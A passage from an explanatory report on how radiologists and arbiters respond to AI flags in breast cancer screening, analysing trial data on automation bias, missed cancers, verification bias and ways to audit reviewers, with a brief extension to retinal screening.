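The way the system displayed its results may explain this. It outlined any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose three outlined areas scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. A reader worried about an area may have found a score of 35 reassuring, even though the researchers counted the case as a false alarm.

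Both results mean that readers recalled fewer women with AI, which would also happen if they had become stricter for any other reason. Everyone read without AI first, so the study cannot rule out a change between the two rounds. Eye-tracking offers some evidence that the AI was responsible. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that readers' eye movements changed only in cases where the AI was wrong. The changes were small, though. On cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47.

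The Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which half the women had cancer, also found that AI mostly moved readers towards clearing women. With AI, readers in the two reading positions switched from recall to clearance 168 times and from clearance to recall only six times. Of the 168 women cleared after a switch, 111 were healthy and 57 had cancer. After the consensus discussions, the radiologists using AI had missed 39 cancers that they found without it, and had found 16 that they missed without it.

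Nearly all the switches came in cases that the radiologists had graded as only moderately suspicious. They changed 161 of 416 readings at that grade, but only one of 229 at the highest grade. They deferred to the AI when they were unsure, which is sensible if the AI is good at doubtful cases. About a third of the moderately suspicious mammograms on which they deferred contained cancer.

### The case that people discount it

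ScreenTrustCAD supplies the main evidence on the other side, because it recorded what consensus groups did with real patients. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. The first four columns of figures below come from *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025). The last column is the number of cancers found divided by the number of cases flagged.

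| Who flagged the case | Cases flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

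The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the published total, but this makes no difference to the pattern.

The groups took the AI's flags into account but gave more weight to a second radiologist's, even though the AI's flags carried more information about cancer. When one radiologist had flagged a case, a further flag from the AI was associated with nearly four times the odds of recall, and a further flag from the second radiologist with about eight times the odds. The number of cancers found per 100 flagged cases, however, was about 20 times as high with the extra AI flag and about three times as high with the extra radiologist's flag.

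Radiologists in another field describe a similar attitude. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only four said they looked less carefully after a negative AI result. The Nottingham experiment suggests that such self-reports may be too optimistic, though it tested different people on a different task.

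### Did the Swedish groups recall too few women?

Of the women recalled on an AI flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag. This gap suggests that the final reviewers demanded much stronger evidence from the AI, but it doesn't establish that they did. PPV measures the average risk among the women recalled, whereas the decision to recall more women depends on the risk of the next woman who would be recalled.

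Women recalled on the AI's flag alone could have a higher PPV than those recalled on one radiologist's flag even if the groups applied the same standard to both. Suppose the groups recalled every woman whose chance of cancer they put above 1%. The AI-only flags might include 30 women with a 60% chance of cancer, because both radiologists had missed something that was obvious once the AI marked it. Another 56 might have a 2% chance, and the remaining 1,800 less than 1%. The groups would then recall 86 women and find about 19 cancers, a PPV of 22%. If the 263 women recalled on one radiologist's flag each had a chance of about 3.4%, their PPV would be about 3.4%. Recalling more of the AI-only cases would add mostly false alarms.

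Reviewers also have reasons other than distrust to treat AI-only flags differently from those raised by one radiologist. Both radiologists have cleared an AI-only case, whereas they disagree about a case that only one of them flagged. The researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that the AI-only mammograms may have contained less obvious signs of cancer. In Aberdeen, too, the panel usually dismissed a flag because the marked area looked benign or had not changed.

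Comparing cases with two flags gives a firmer result. The groups recalled only 39% of the women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, yet these cases yielded 9.7 cancers per 100. They recalled 57% of the women flagged by both radiologists, and these cases yielded 1.4 per 100. The second set could match the first set's known cancer rate only if about 52 of the 269 women sent home (19%) had cancer. That is very unlikely, since only 2.5% of the women recalled from the same set had it. The groups almost certainly recalled a smaller share of the set in which cancer was more common.

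Even so, the groups may have recalled too many women whom the AI had passed, rather than dismissed too many AI flags. They recalled 623 women without an AI flag and found 18 cancers, about 34 false alarms per cancer. They recalled 730 women with a flag and found 217 cancers, just over two false alarms per cancer.

Follow-up of the dismissed women could settle the question. The researchers would need to count interval and next-round cancers, check whether each was at the site the AI had marked, and group the women by AI score. They could then compare the results with the panels' recalls, 360 women whose average chance of cancer was 2.5%. If an identifiable group of dismissed women, such as those with high AI scores, turned out to have had a visible cancer more often than that, the panels were stricter with AI flags than with their colleagues' flags.

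The ScreenTrustCAD team said it would analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed. The last women joined the trial in June 2022, but the team does not appear to have published that analysis as of December 2026. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported on a comparison of screening at the same hospital before and after AI permanently replaced one radiologist. Both periods lie outside the trial, so the comparison provides no data on what happened to the women who were sent home during it. The closest substitute is the long follow-up in the British AIMS study, where Warren and colleagues found 93 cancers among the women for whom arbiters had overruled the AI.

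### Better corrections, worse results

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Strasbourg that tested whether radiologists treat AI opinions differently from human ones. Four radiologists, acting as second readers, each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first opinion came from a person or an AI system, and whether to reveal its source. Marks from both sources looked the same on the screen. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and that decision was final.

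The second readers' final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI gave the first opinion and 85.0% when a person did. After adjusting for whether the first opinion was correct, however, the second readers' odds of reaching the correct answer were about 2.1 times as high when that opinion came from the AI.

Both results can be true because the AI made many more mistakes than the human first readers, so the second readers could remove far more errors and still end up with more. On its own, the AI assessed 74.0% of breasts correctly, compared with an average of 84.5% for the first readers. Per 1,000 breasts, the second readers reduced errors from 260 to 192 when the AI went first, and from 155 to 150 when a person did. The paper's abstract gives the final AI-first figures as the AI's own performance, which obscures how much the second readers improved on it.

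When the AI read first, the second reading mostly reduced false alarms. Specificity rose from 71.5% to 79.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 83.6% to 85.2%. When a person read first, sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.7%. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks, all of them from the AI. They were good at removing the AI's false marks but much less good at finding cancers it had missed, which fits the Nottingham results.

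Besides scepticism, the odds ratio may reflect that the AI's errors were easier to spot, because it is adjusted for whether a first opinion was wrong but not for how obvious the error was. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

The researchers randomised whether second readers knew the first reader's identity, which makes this a cleaner test. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, so they are shares of all readings, not of the first readers' errors. The reported p value of 0.029 matches a simple test that treats every reading as independent, although only four people did the readings.

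An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues found that the labelled source of advice made little difference. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference* reports that inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. In Strasbourg, the second readers had studied a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes before they began. Knowing that a mark came from the AI may have helped them because they knew which kinds of error to look for. If so, a label alone would be less useful to a reviewer without that preparation.

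The Strasbourg sample also differed greatly from screening. Nearly four in ten women had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms. Sossavi and colleagues reweighted the results to a cancer rate of 0.6% and obtained recall rates of 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a person first. Both are at least four times the English rate. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases but not the behaviour of readers who have grown used to seeing cancer. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI. The AI's poor specificity is unfavourable to the company, but outside researchers would still need to repeat the comparison with another system.

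### When do people follow the AI?

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what people had to check. A reviewer can check an AI mark by looking at one place, but must search the whole mammogram again to check that nothing was left unmarked. A suggested grade is also hard to check because it sums up the whole image. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which automation bias grew as the machine's output became harder to verify. That would explain why experienced readers in Nottingham coped with false marks but missed cancers the AI hadn't marked.

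A final reviewer who handles only AI-flagged cases mostly has the easier kind of check. Where AI is the second reader, arbiters also receive cases that a person has flagged and the AI has cleared, and the AI's decision could sway them. The Swedish consensus groups recalled many women without an AI flag, so they don't seem to have been swayed much. But they decided together after two radiologists had read each case, whereas the readers in Nottingham worked alone.

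Showing people the AI's opinion only after they have judged a case does not reliably protect them from its errors. In Kunar's experiments, people made better use of prompts that appeared after a first judgement. In the Milan study, wrong advice had almost the same effect whether it came before or after the radiologists' first judgement. It may even have had less effect when it came first, since some of the wrong answers in that condition would have occurred without any advice. One difference is that Kunar's volunteers saw a box around a suspicious area, while the Milan radiologists saw a competing grade for a case they had already judged.

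The Milan team still recommends that readers record an opinion before they see the AI's. An arbitration centre that did this could measure how often each source changes an arbiter's mind, and whether the change improves the decision. It could also combine the arbiter's and the AI's opinions by a fixed rule, instead of asking the arbiter to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this approach more accurate than giving people AI advice.

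Experience protects readers from some AI errors more than others. When wrong advice came first, the least experienced radiologists in Milan followed it in 41.7% of cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, although each group had only two people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks on brain scans made inexperienced readers much more suspicious but had no effect on very experienced ones. Experiments with trainees probably overstate how often false flags would mislead arbiters, who are usually senior. The Nottingham readers were also senior, but they still missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

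Resisting wrong advice also takes time. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites a study by Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists averaged 89 seconds when they reached the right answer despite a wrong suggestion, compared with 79 seconds overall. An arbiter with a long queue may be less willing to take the extra time, whether the easier choice is to accept the AI's flag or to dismiss it.

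The share of false alarms probably influences how final reviewers treat flags more than anything else. The radiologists in the 2023 grading experiment first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. In Aberdeen, nearly all the flags were false, and the panel dismissed most of them. German radiologists, whose prompts were right much more often, accepted nearly half. These programmes differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that people learn from experience how far to trust a system. In the brain haemorrhage survey, fewer than one in five radiologists thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable.

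However, a reviewer who learns only the average yield of AI flags will give too little weight to the flags most likely to indicate cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI-flagged cases yielded one cancer per 100 when neither radiologist had flagged them and 28 per 100 when both had. The consensus groups could not have known these yields during the trial. A group that knew them would have good reason to spend longer on a case flagged by the AI and one radiologist than on a case flagged by both radiologists but not the AI.

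## What about cancers the AI does not flag, and how are wrong dismissals discovered?

If people see only the cases that an AI system flags, they cannot catch the cancers it misses. MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening to report results, avoided this problem because a radiologist read every mammogram. Cancers that a reviewer wrongly dismisses are usually discovered only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, so reviewers can repeat the same mistake for years without knowing.

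### A limit that no reviewer can raise

When people review only flagged cases,

sensitivity of the whole system = sensitivity of the AI × share of flagged cancers that the reviewer recalls.

In the earlier illustration, the AI flagged 68 of the 80 cancers among 10,000 women. A reviewer who recalled 90% of those 68 would find about 61, so the system's sensitivity would be 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. A perfect reviewer would find all 68 and raise it to 85%. The other 12 women's cases never reach the reviewer, so better training or a larger panel would not help them. To find their cancers, the programme would have to lower the AI's operating point, use better software or have someone read the unflagged cases.

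The calculation also assumes that the AI processes every mammogram. In AIMS, the AI could not process the images of 8.7% of women. If a service treated these women as unflagged, and cancer was as common among them as among the rest, sensitivity would fall from 76.5% to about 70%. The software fault in Aberdeen, which kept 29% of the women's images from the AI, was harmless only because two people read every mammogram. A service that relied on flags would have to make sure it never treated a missing AI result as a negative one, for example by sending every case without an AI score to two human readers.

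*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* covers 122,969 Norwegian screenings in which two readers had found 752 cancers and another 205 had later appeared as interval cancers. The AI system, Transpara, gave its top score of 10 to 653 of the 752 and to no more than 100 of the 205. If radiologists had read only the cases that scored 10, and had judged them as they did at the time, they would have found 653 of the 957 cancers, or 68%. Even if every interval cancer was already visible at screening, a perfect reviewer of the same cases would have found at most 753, about as many as the two readers found by reading every case.

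The limit on sensitivity is higher when a person reads alongside the AI. In AIMS, a human reader and the AI together marked 473 of the 723 cancers, so the arbiters could have reached a sensitivity of 65%, compared with 56% when both readers were human.

### What the Swedish trial tested

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19 of them. In the AI group, only the mammograms with the top score of 10, about a tenth of the total, had a second reader, so the number of readings fell by 44%.

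The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
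| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. AI-supported reading would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading, a margin chosen in advance. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit was below the 20% margin.

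It passed narrowly, however. By a rough calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 20%. The result is good evidence that cutting readings by 44% did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but weak evidence that AI reduced them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The same caution applies to the counts of large and aggressive tumours, which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive.

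The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the double-reading group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so most of the other 65 were probably present in the double-reading group too, but had not yet been found. Some would be found at the next screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

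Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round, which should show how many of the extra cancers were found early rather than needlessly. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible on the original mammograms. It is running the AI on the double-reading group's images as well, because the trial changed two things at once. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and that reader had the AI's marks. Comparing women with similar scores in the two groups should help show what the marks contributed.

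### Why MASAI does not support reviewing only the flagged cases

Radiologists in MASAI read every mammogram, including the low-scoring ones, so the trial cannot show what would have happened if those had gone unread. The Norwegian figures come from the same commercial system and allow a guess. In the Norwegian data, 13% of the cancers found at screening had scored below 10. If the share was the same in MASAI, about 45 of the AI group's 338 cancers were found by a single radiologist. If nobody had read those mammograms, and just 12 of the 45 cancers had been diagnosed before the next screening, the AI group would have had more interval cancers than the double-reading group.

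A missed cancer has longer to grow in England, where women are screened every three years, than in Sweden, where they usually return after 18 months to two years. A workflow that is safe in Sweden might therefore lead to more interval cancers in England.

In AJMC's *Change is Coming*, Jessie Gommers, the paper's lead author, says the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workload. This fairly modest claim seems right for a service that keeps one human reader on every case. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

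Results from a Danish regional rollout support the same conclusion. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. PPV rose from 22.6% to 33.6%, and readers' workload fell by 33.5%. If every mammogram still had at least one human reader, that reduction means about two-thirds had only one.

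A change of threshold alone cannot both increase the number of cancers detected and reduce false alarms. But the groups were not randomised, and the readers, equipment or women attending may have changed along with the software. Detection and recall figures also do not measure how many cancers the single readers missed. The programme would have to count interval cancers to find that out.

### Can AI clear mammograms on its own?

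A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI by testing a workflow in which nobody reads the lowest-risk cases. The trial assessed mammograms from 31,301 women in two ways in parallel (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). The first was ordinary double reading, in which neither reader saw the other's opinion. In the second, the AI labelled low-risk examinations normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help (OncoDaily, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*).

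The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2026). It also increased recalls by 14.8% and failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recall. Both increases occurred among women who had standard digital mammography, while recall and detection rates were stable among those who had tomosynthesis.

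This is the best evidence so far for letting AI clear cases alone, because the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. But clearing cases without a radiologist reading them cannot find any cancers. The gain must have come from the AI's help with the remaining third of the examinations, and it could have outweighed some cancers missed in the cases the AI cleared. A programme that gave radiologists the same help and also had someone read the low-risk cases might have found more. Comparing the two strategies also cannot reveal cancers that both missed.

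How much a programme would lose depends on how many cases it lets the AI clear. The Norwegian simulation makes it possible to work out where the cancers were:

| AI score | Share of examinations | Cancers found by two readers | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 653 | 19 |
| 8–9 | 20% | 66 | 370 |
| 6–7 | 20% | 16 | 1,500 |
| 1–5 | 50% | 17 | 3,600 |

Letting the AI clear scores of 1 to 5 would have halved the reading and missed 17 of the 752 cancers (2%). Clearing scores of 6 and 7 as well would have missed another 16, and adding scores of 8 and 9 would have missed 66 more. The case for clearing the lower half automatically is therefore reasonable, especially where radiologists are scarce, but the case for reading only the top tenth is poor. PRAIM's figures also suggest that cancers are rare among the cases an AI classifies as normal, though human readers there found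 20 cancers among them.

In ScreenTrustCAD, "AI alone" refers to cases that the AI flagged and a consensus group then recalled, after two radiologists had also read them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Because the radiologists had also read the flagged cases, this result supports reading only those cases less strongly than it appears to.

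The groups found 217 cancers among the cases the AI flagged, and at least one radiologist had also flagged 198 of them. The groups rarely recalled a woman whom only the AI had flagged, so they might well have dismissed some of those 198 if no radiologist had flagged them too. The result shows that the AI flagged most of the cancers, but not that people who saw only its flags would have recognised them.

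### Why dismissed cancers stay hidden

A programme that judges its reviewers only by the women they recalled will overestimate how well they perform. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises whenever a test result determines who gets the definitive examination.

The next table compares two hypothetical reviewers, one lenient and one strict. Each reviews the 961 flagged cases from the earlier illustration, 68 of which are cancers.

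| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Known within weeks** | | |
| Women recalled | 300 | 102 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 34 |
| PPV | 20% | 33% |
| **Known after years, if at all** | | |
| Flagged cancers dismissed | 8 | 34 |
| Cancers the AI did not flag | 12 | 12 |
| Sensitivity of the whole system | 75% | 43% |

The strict reviewer sent home half the women with flagged cancers, but looks more discerning on the early figures, with a third of the recalls and a higher PPV. If a manager calculated sensitivity from the recalled women alone, both reviewers would score 100%, because the data would include only cancers they had recalled.

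The number of cancers found distinguishes the two arbiters only because they had identical queues. Real arbiters see different cases, few of which are cancers. At the rates in the earlier illustration, a centre that screened 25,000 women a year and used AI as an additional reader would have about ten flagged cancers a year in its review queue. An arbiter could find four of them one year and seven the next by chance alone.

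Cancers that the AI passed are even harder to notice than those wrongly dismissed, because a dismissed case has a record of the flag that investigators can look up later. If the AI passed a mammogram and nobody read it, no human decision can be linked to a later diagnosis, and the programme could easily attribute the diagnosis to a fast-growing tumour.

### Waiting for the cancer registry

The most complete check is to link screening records to a cancer registry, a database of everyone diagnosed with cancer in a country or region. This covers every woman screened, whether or not the AI flagged her, and requires no extra reading of mammograms. In Norway, registry data showed how many women dismissed at consensus were later diagnosed with cancer.

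The main drawback of using interval cancers to find wrong dismissals is delay. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By the time a programme learns how an AI system performed, it may have installed a newer version that misses different cancers. To work out what went wrong, the programme has to store the software version, score, marks and operating point used for each woman.

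A registry also cannot show whether anyone could have seen the cancer at the time. To judge that, radiologists have to re-examine the old mammogram. If they know the outcome, they may see signs that would not have justified a recall at the time. A fairer method is to mix the old images with those of healthy women and have them read by radiologists who don't know which is which.

### How many cases would someone have to reread?

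A centre that does not want to wait could ask someone to reread a random sample of cases that nobody recalled. The average number of rereads needed to find one missed cancer is

1 / (rate of visible missed cancers × share of them that the rereader recognises).

In the Norwegian data, 1.7 of every 1,000 screenings led to an interval cancer, and earlier reviews had classified 20–30% of such cancers as missed. The midpoint of that range gives about 0.43 visible but missed cancers per 1,000 screenings. If the rereader recognises 80% of them, a centre would need about 2,900 rereads to find one on average, and about 8,800 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 45 seconds each, 8,800 rereads would take 110 hours. The true yield might be somewhat higher, since the calculation leaves out visible cancers that surfaced only at the next screening.

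A centre that found one missed cancer would still know little about how many there are. To estimate the rate to within about 30%, it would have to find around 43, which would take more than 120,000 rereads. Random rereading is therefore a poor way for a single centre to measure ordinary misses.

Rereading is much better at catching a serious breakdown. If a fault caused the AI to pass every mammogram from one machine and no one else read them, about seven in every 1,000 of the women passed might have cancer. About 530 rereads from that machine would then give the same rereader a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer. A drop in the flagging rate would probably reveal the fault sooner.

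Centres can also improve the yield by sampling more cases from just below the operating point. In Norway, reading the cases that scored 8 or 9 would find one cancer in about every 370, compared with one in every 3,600 among cases that scored 1 to 5. As long as a centre knows what share of each group it sampled, it can weight the results to estimate the total. It should still include some low-scoring cases, because otherwise it would miss any kind of cancer that the AI consistently scores low.

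Dismissed flags include an even higher share of cancers, but a second opinion may not be enough to reveal the mistakes. The AIMS arbiters overruled the AI on 2,400 women, of whom at least 48, or one in 50, had a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. If a new reviewer recognised a quarter of these cancers, roughly the share of flagged early cancers that the original arbiters accepted, a centre would find one cancer for every 200 rereads. But the AIMS arbiters also accepted about a quarter of the AI's flags on healthy women, and at that rate those 200 rereads would produce about 50 false alarms.

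Rereading alone cannot reliably show which dismissals were wrong, because the rereader looks at the same ambiguous image. The old Dutch practice of testing every woman whose readers disagreed showed this much more clearly. A programme could test a random fraction of the women whose flags it dismissed, perhaps with a different kind of scan, and estimate within months how often its dismissals are wrong. It would have to justify the extra tests to these women, most of whom would be healthy.

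### Planting known cancers

A more direct way to test reviewers is to insert old mammograms from women known to have had cancer and count how many of these women the reviewers recall. This gives an immediate result, and the total number of cancers is known. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, and Evans and colleagues used the method in a working clinic.

However, planted cancers make cancer more common in the arbiters' queue. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, a centre would need to plant roughly 60 cancers. The illustrative centre that screens 25,000 women would send its arbiters about 2,160 flagged cases a year, ten of them real cancers. Adding 60 planted cancers would raise prevalence in the queue from 0.5% to 3.2%. This would probably make arbiters more willing to recall women, so the test would overstate how many cancers they normally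 catch.

Several centres could reduce this effect by each planting a few cases and combining the results, although that would measure their arbiters as a group, not individually. The choice of cases matters just as much. The AIMS arbiters showed that people can do well on obvious cancers and badly on early ones, so a test of obvious cancers would give a reassuring result even if reviewers did badly on difficult ones. Past interval cancers that the AI had correctly marked would be a better choice.

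Planted cases test only the reviewer. To test the AI, a programme could keep a file of interval cancers and run every new software version on it before use. This would show whether the new version fails to flag cancers that the old one flagged, but not how it would perform on images from new equipment.

### Would feedback help?

Arbiters hear about false alarms promptly, which may be making them stricter. Telling them about the cancers they dismissed would at least balance this feedback, and it might improve their judgement.

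But an arbiter has few mistakes to learn from. If a centre dismissed 600 disputed cases a year and the Norwegian rate applied, about eight of the women would later be diagnosed with cancer. Not all of those cancers would have been visible at the time, and the arbiter would not learn of some until three years later. Pooling cases from many centres would give arbiters more to study. They would also need to see dismissed cases in which the woman turned out to be healthy, since reviewing only missed cancers could teach them to recall almost everyone.

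A sensible programme would use registry linkage as its main measure, because it is the only method that covers every woman, including those whom neither the AI nor a person found suspicious. The other methods would serve as early warnings. Planted cases are better for checking arbiters, and rereading cases near the AI's operating point is better for checking those it does not flag.

### The British and American trials

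EDITH, a British trial that began recruiting in November 2026, should provide much firmer evidence on interval cancers. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*, 2025). Each centre will use one AI system, chosen at random, and will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arrangements.

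On some days, two people will read the mammograms as usual. On others, AI will replace the second reader and look for cancers the first may have missed. On the remaining days, AI will sort the cases before anyone reads them. One person will read those with a low score and two will read those with a high score, knowing the AI's result. Cases with a very high score will always go to arbitration. At least one person will read every mammogram, and people will make all the final decisions.

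The researchers will look for at least one more cancer detected per 1,000 women and accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. Women whose mammograms the AI cannot read will have ordinary double reading but still count in the group their clinic day was assigned to, so the trial will measure how the whole service performs, including the AI's failures. It will also record how often cases go to arbitration and how readers' behaviour varies with batch length and time on task, which could fill some gaps in research on arbiters.

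The trial started later than planned. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* said it would start in April 2025 with five AI systems. Recruitment later began at Cambridge University Hospitals with four companies taking part, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

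In PRISM, a $16 million American trial, radiologists will read screening mammograms either alone or with AI support, according to Hoodline's *SoCal Docs Roll Dice On $16M AI Mammogram Shakeup* (2025). The trial will cover hundreds of thousands of mammograms at academic medical centres, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*. Because single reading is the norm in the United States, the radiologist who sees the AI's advice will usually be both the first and final reader. PRISM can therefore show whether AI helps a radiologist working alone, but it will provide less evidence about arbitration. The trial does not appear to have published any results as of December 2026.

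EDITH's first analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled, before the interval cancers are known. The later analysis of interval cancers should be far more precise than MASAI's. If 2.9 of every 1,000 women developed an interval cancer, as in the East Midlands after a negative screening, each group of 220,000 would have about 640. If two groups had equal rates, the 95% confidence interval for the relative difference between them would run from roughly 10% lower to 12% higher, or slightly wider once the researchers allow for the assignment of whole clinic days. The interval cancer results are unlikely before late 2031, because enrolment is due to continue until November 2028 and the researchers will then wait for every woman to have another screening or more than three years of follow-up.

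## Do the findings apply to human review of AI flags outside breast screening?

The arithmetic of filtering applies to any queue of flagged cases. Reviewers' behaviour in breast screening is a reasonable first guess for how reviewers behave in other fields, and the guess is better the more closely their task resembles reading mammograms. However, the measured rates of recall and dismissal are specific to mammography.

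### Six conditions

Six conditions make breast screening unusually informative. Its readers are trained and see thousands of cases a year. Biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal many of their mistakes. Prevalence changes little from year to year, and tumours do not adapt to escape detection. Programmes agree that a missed cancer and a needless recall are both errors, though not on how to weigh them. A second person often reads the same images, so researchers can compare two opinions.

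The table gives a rough judgement of how far these conditions hold in four other settings.

| | Eye-disease screening | Airport baggage | Hospital alerts | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, high-volume reviewers | Yes | Yes | Trained, but alerts interrupt other work | Varies widely |
| Truth emerges eventually | Partly | Mainly for test items | Often unclear | Sometimes |
| Stable prevalence | Fairly | Unknown for real threats | Varies by ward | Changes with the task and the model |
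| Nobody tries to evade detection | Yes | No | Yes | Not always |
| Agreement on what counts as an error | Varies by disease | Yes | Partly | Often not |
| Second independent opinion | In some programmes | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

### Photographs of the eye

The closest match to breast screening is screening for eye disease, in which readers examine photographs of the retina. England's diabetic eye programme already uses double reading. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested AI as one of the two readers on 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists labelled each image without seeing the AI's output. The researchers then paired the AI's opinion with one specialist's and used a second specialist's label to settle disagreements.

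They did this for age-related macular degeneration (which damages the centre of the retina), diabetic retinopathy, and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the retina).

| | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy | Vein occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists disagreed | 5.7–10.3% | 0.9–1.7% | 0.2–0.3% |
| AI and a specialist disagreed | 6.8–11.2% | 1.8–2.3% | 7.3% |
| AI false alarms corrected | 64–94% | 90–97% | 99.6–100% |
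| AI misses corrected | 2–20 of 67 | 17–20 of 37 | 0–1 of 2 |

As in the British AIMS study of mammograms, AI reduced the total amount of reading but sent more cases to arbitration. Human readings fell from 2.00–2.10 per image to 1.02–1.11, while arbitrations for vein occlusion rose at least 24-fold.

The AI's false alarms were much easier to correct than its misses. Correcting either kind of error required two specialists to disagree with the AI. Both usually disagreed when it had flagged a healthy eye, but when it had passed a diseased eye, at least one of them had often thought the eye looked healthy too.

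Results also depended on which specialists took part. They disagreed most about macular degeneration, and sensitivity with AI ranged from 84.2% to 95.0% depending on which two were included. The three specialists without AI reached 84.5%. Where experts disagree this much, the choice of arbiter can substantially affect a programme's results.

The study is weaker than the breast-screening evidence on two of the six conditions. Its correct answers came from the same three specialists, with a senior ophthalmologist deciding the cases they could not settle. If all three overlooked a disease, the study counted the eye as healthy and any AI flag as a false alarm. It had no equivalent of interval cancers to reveal such mistakes. The researchers also left out images that the senior ophthalmologist could not classify, which are probably the ones an arbiter would find hardest.

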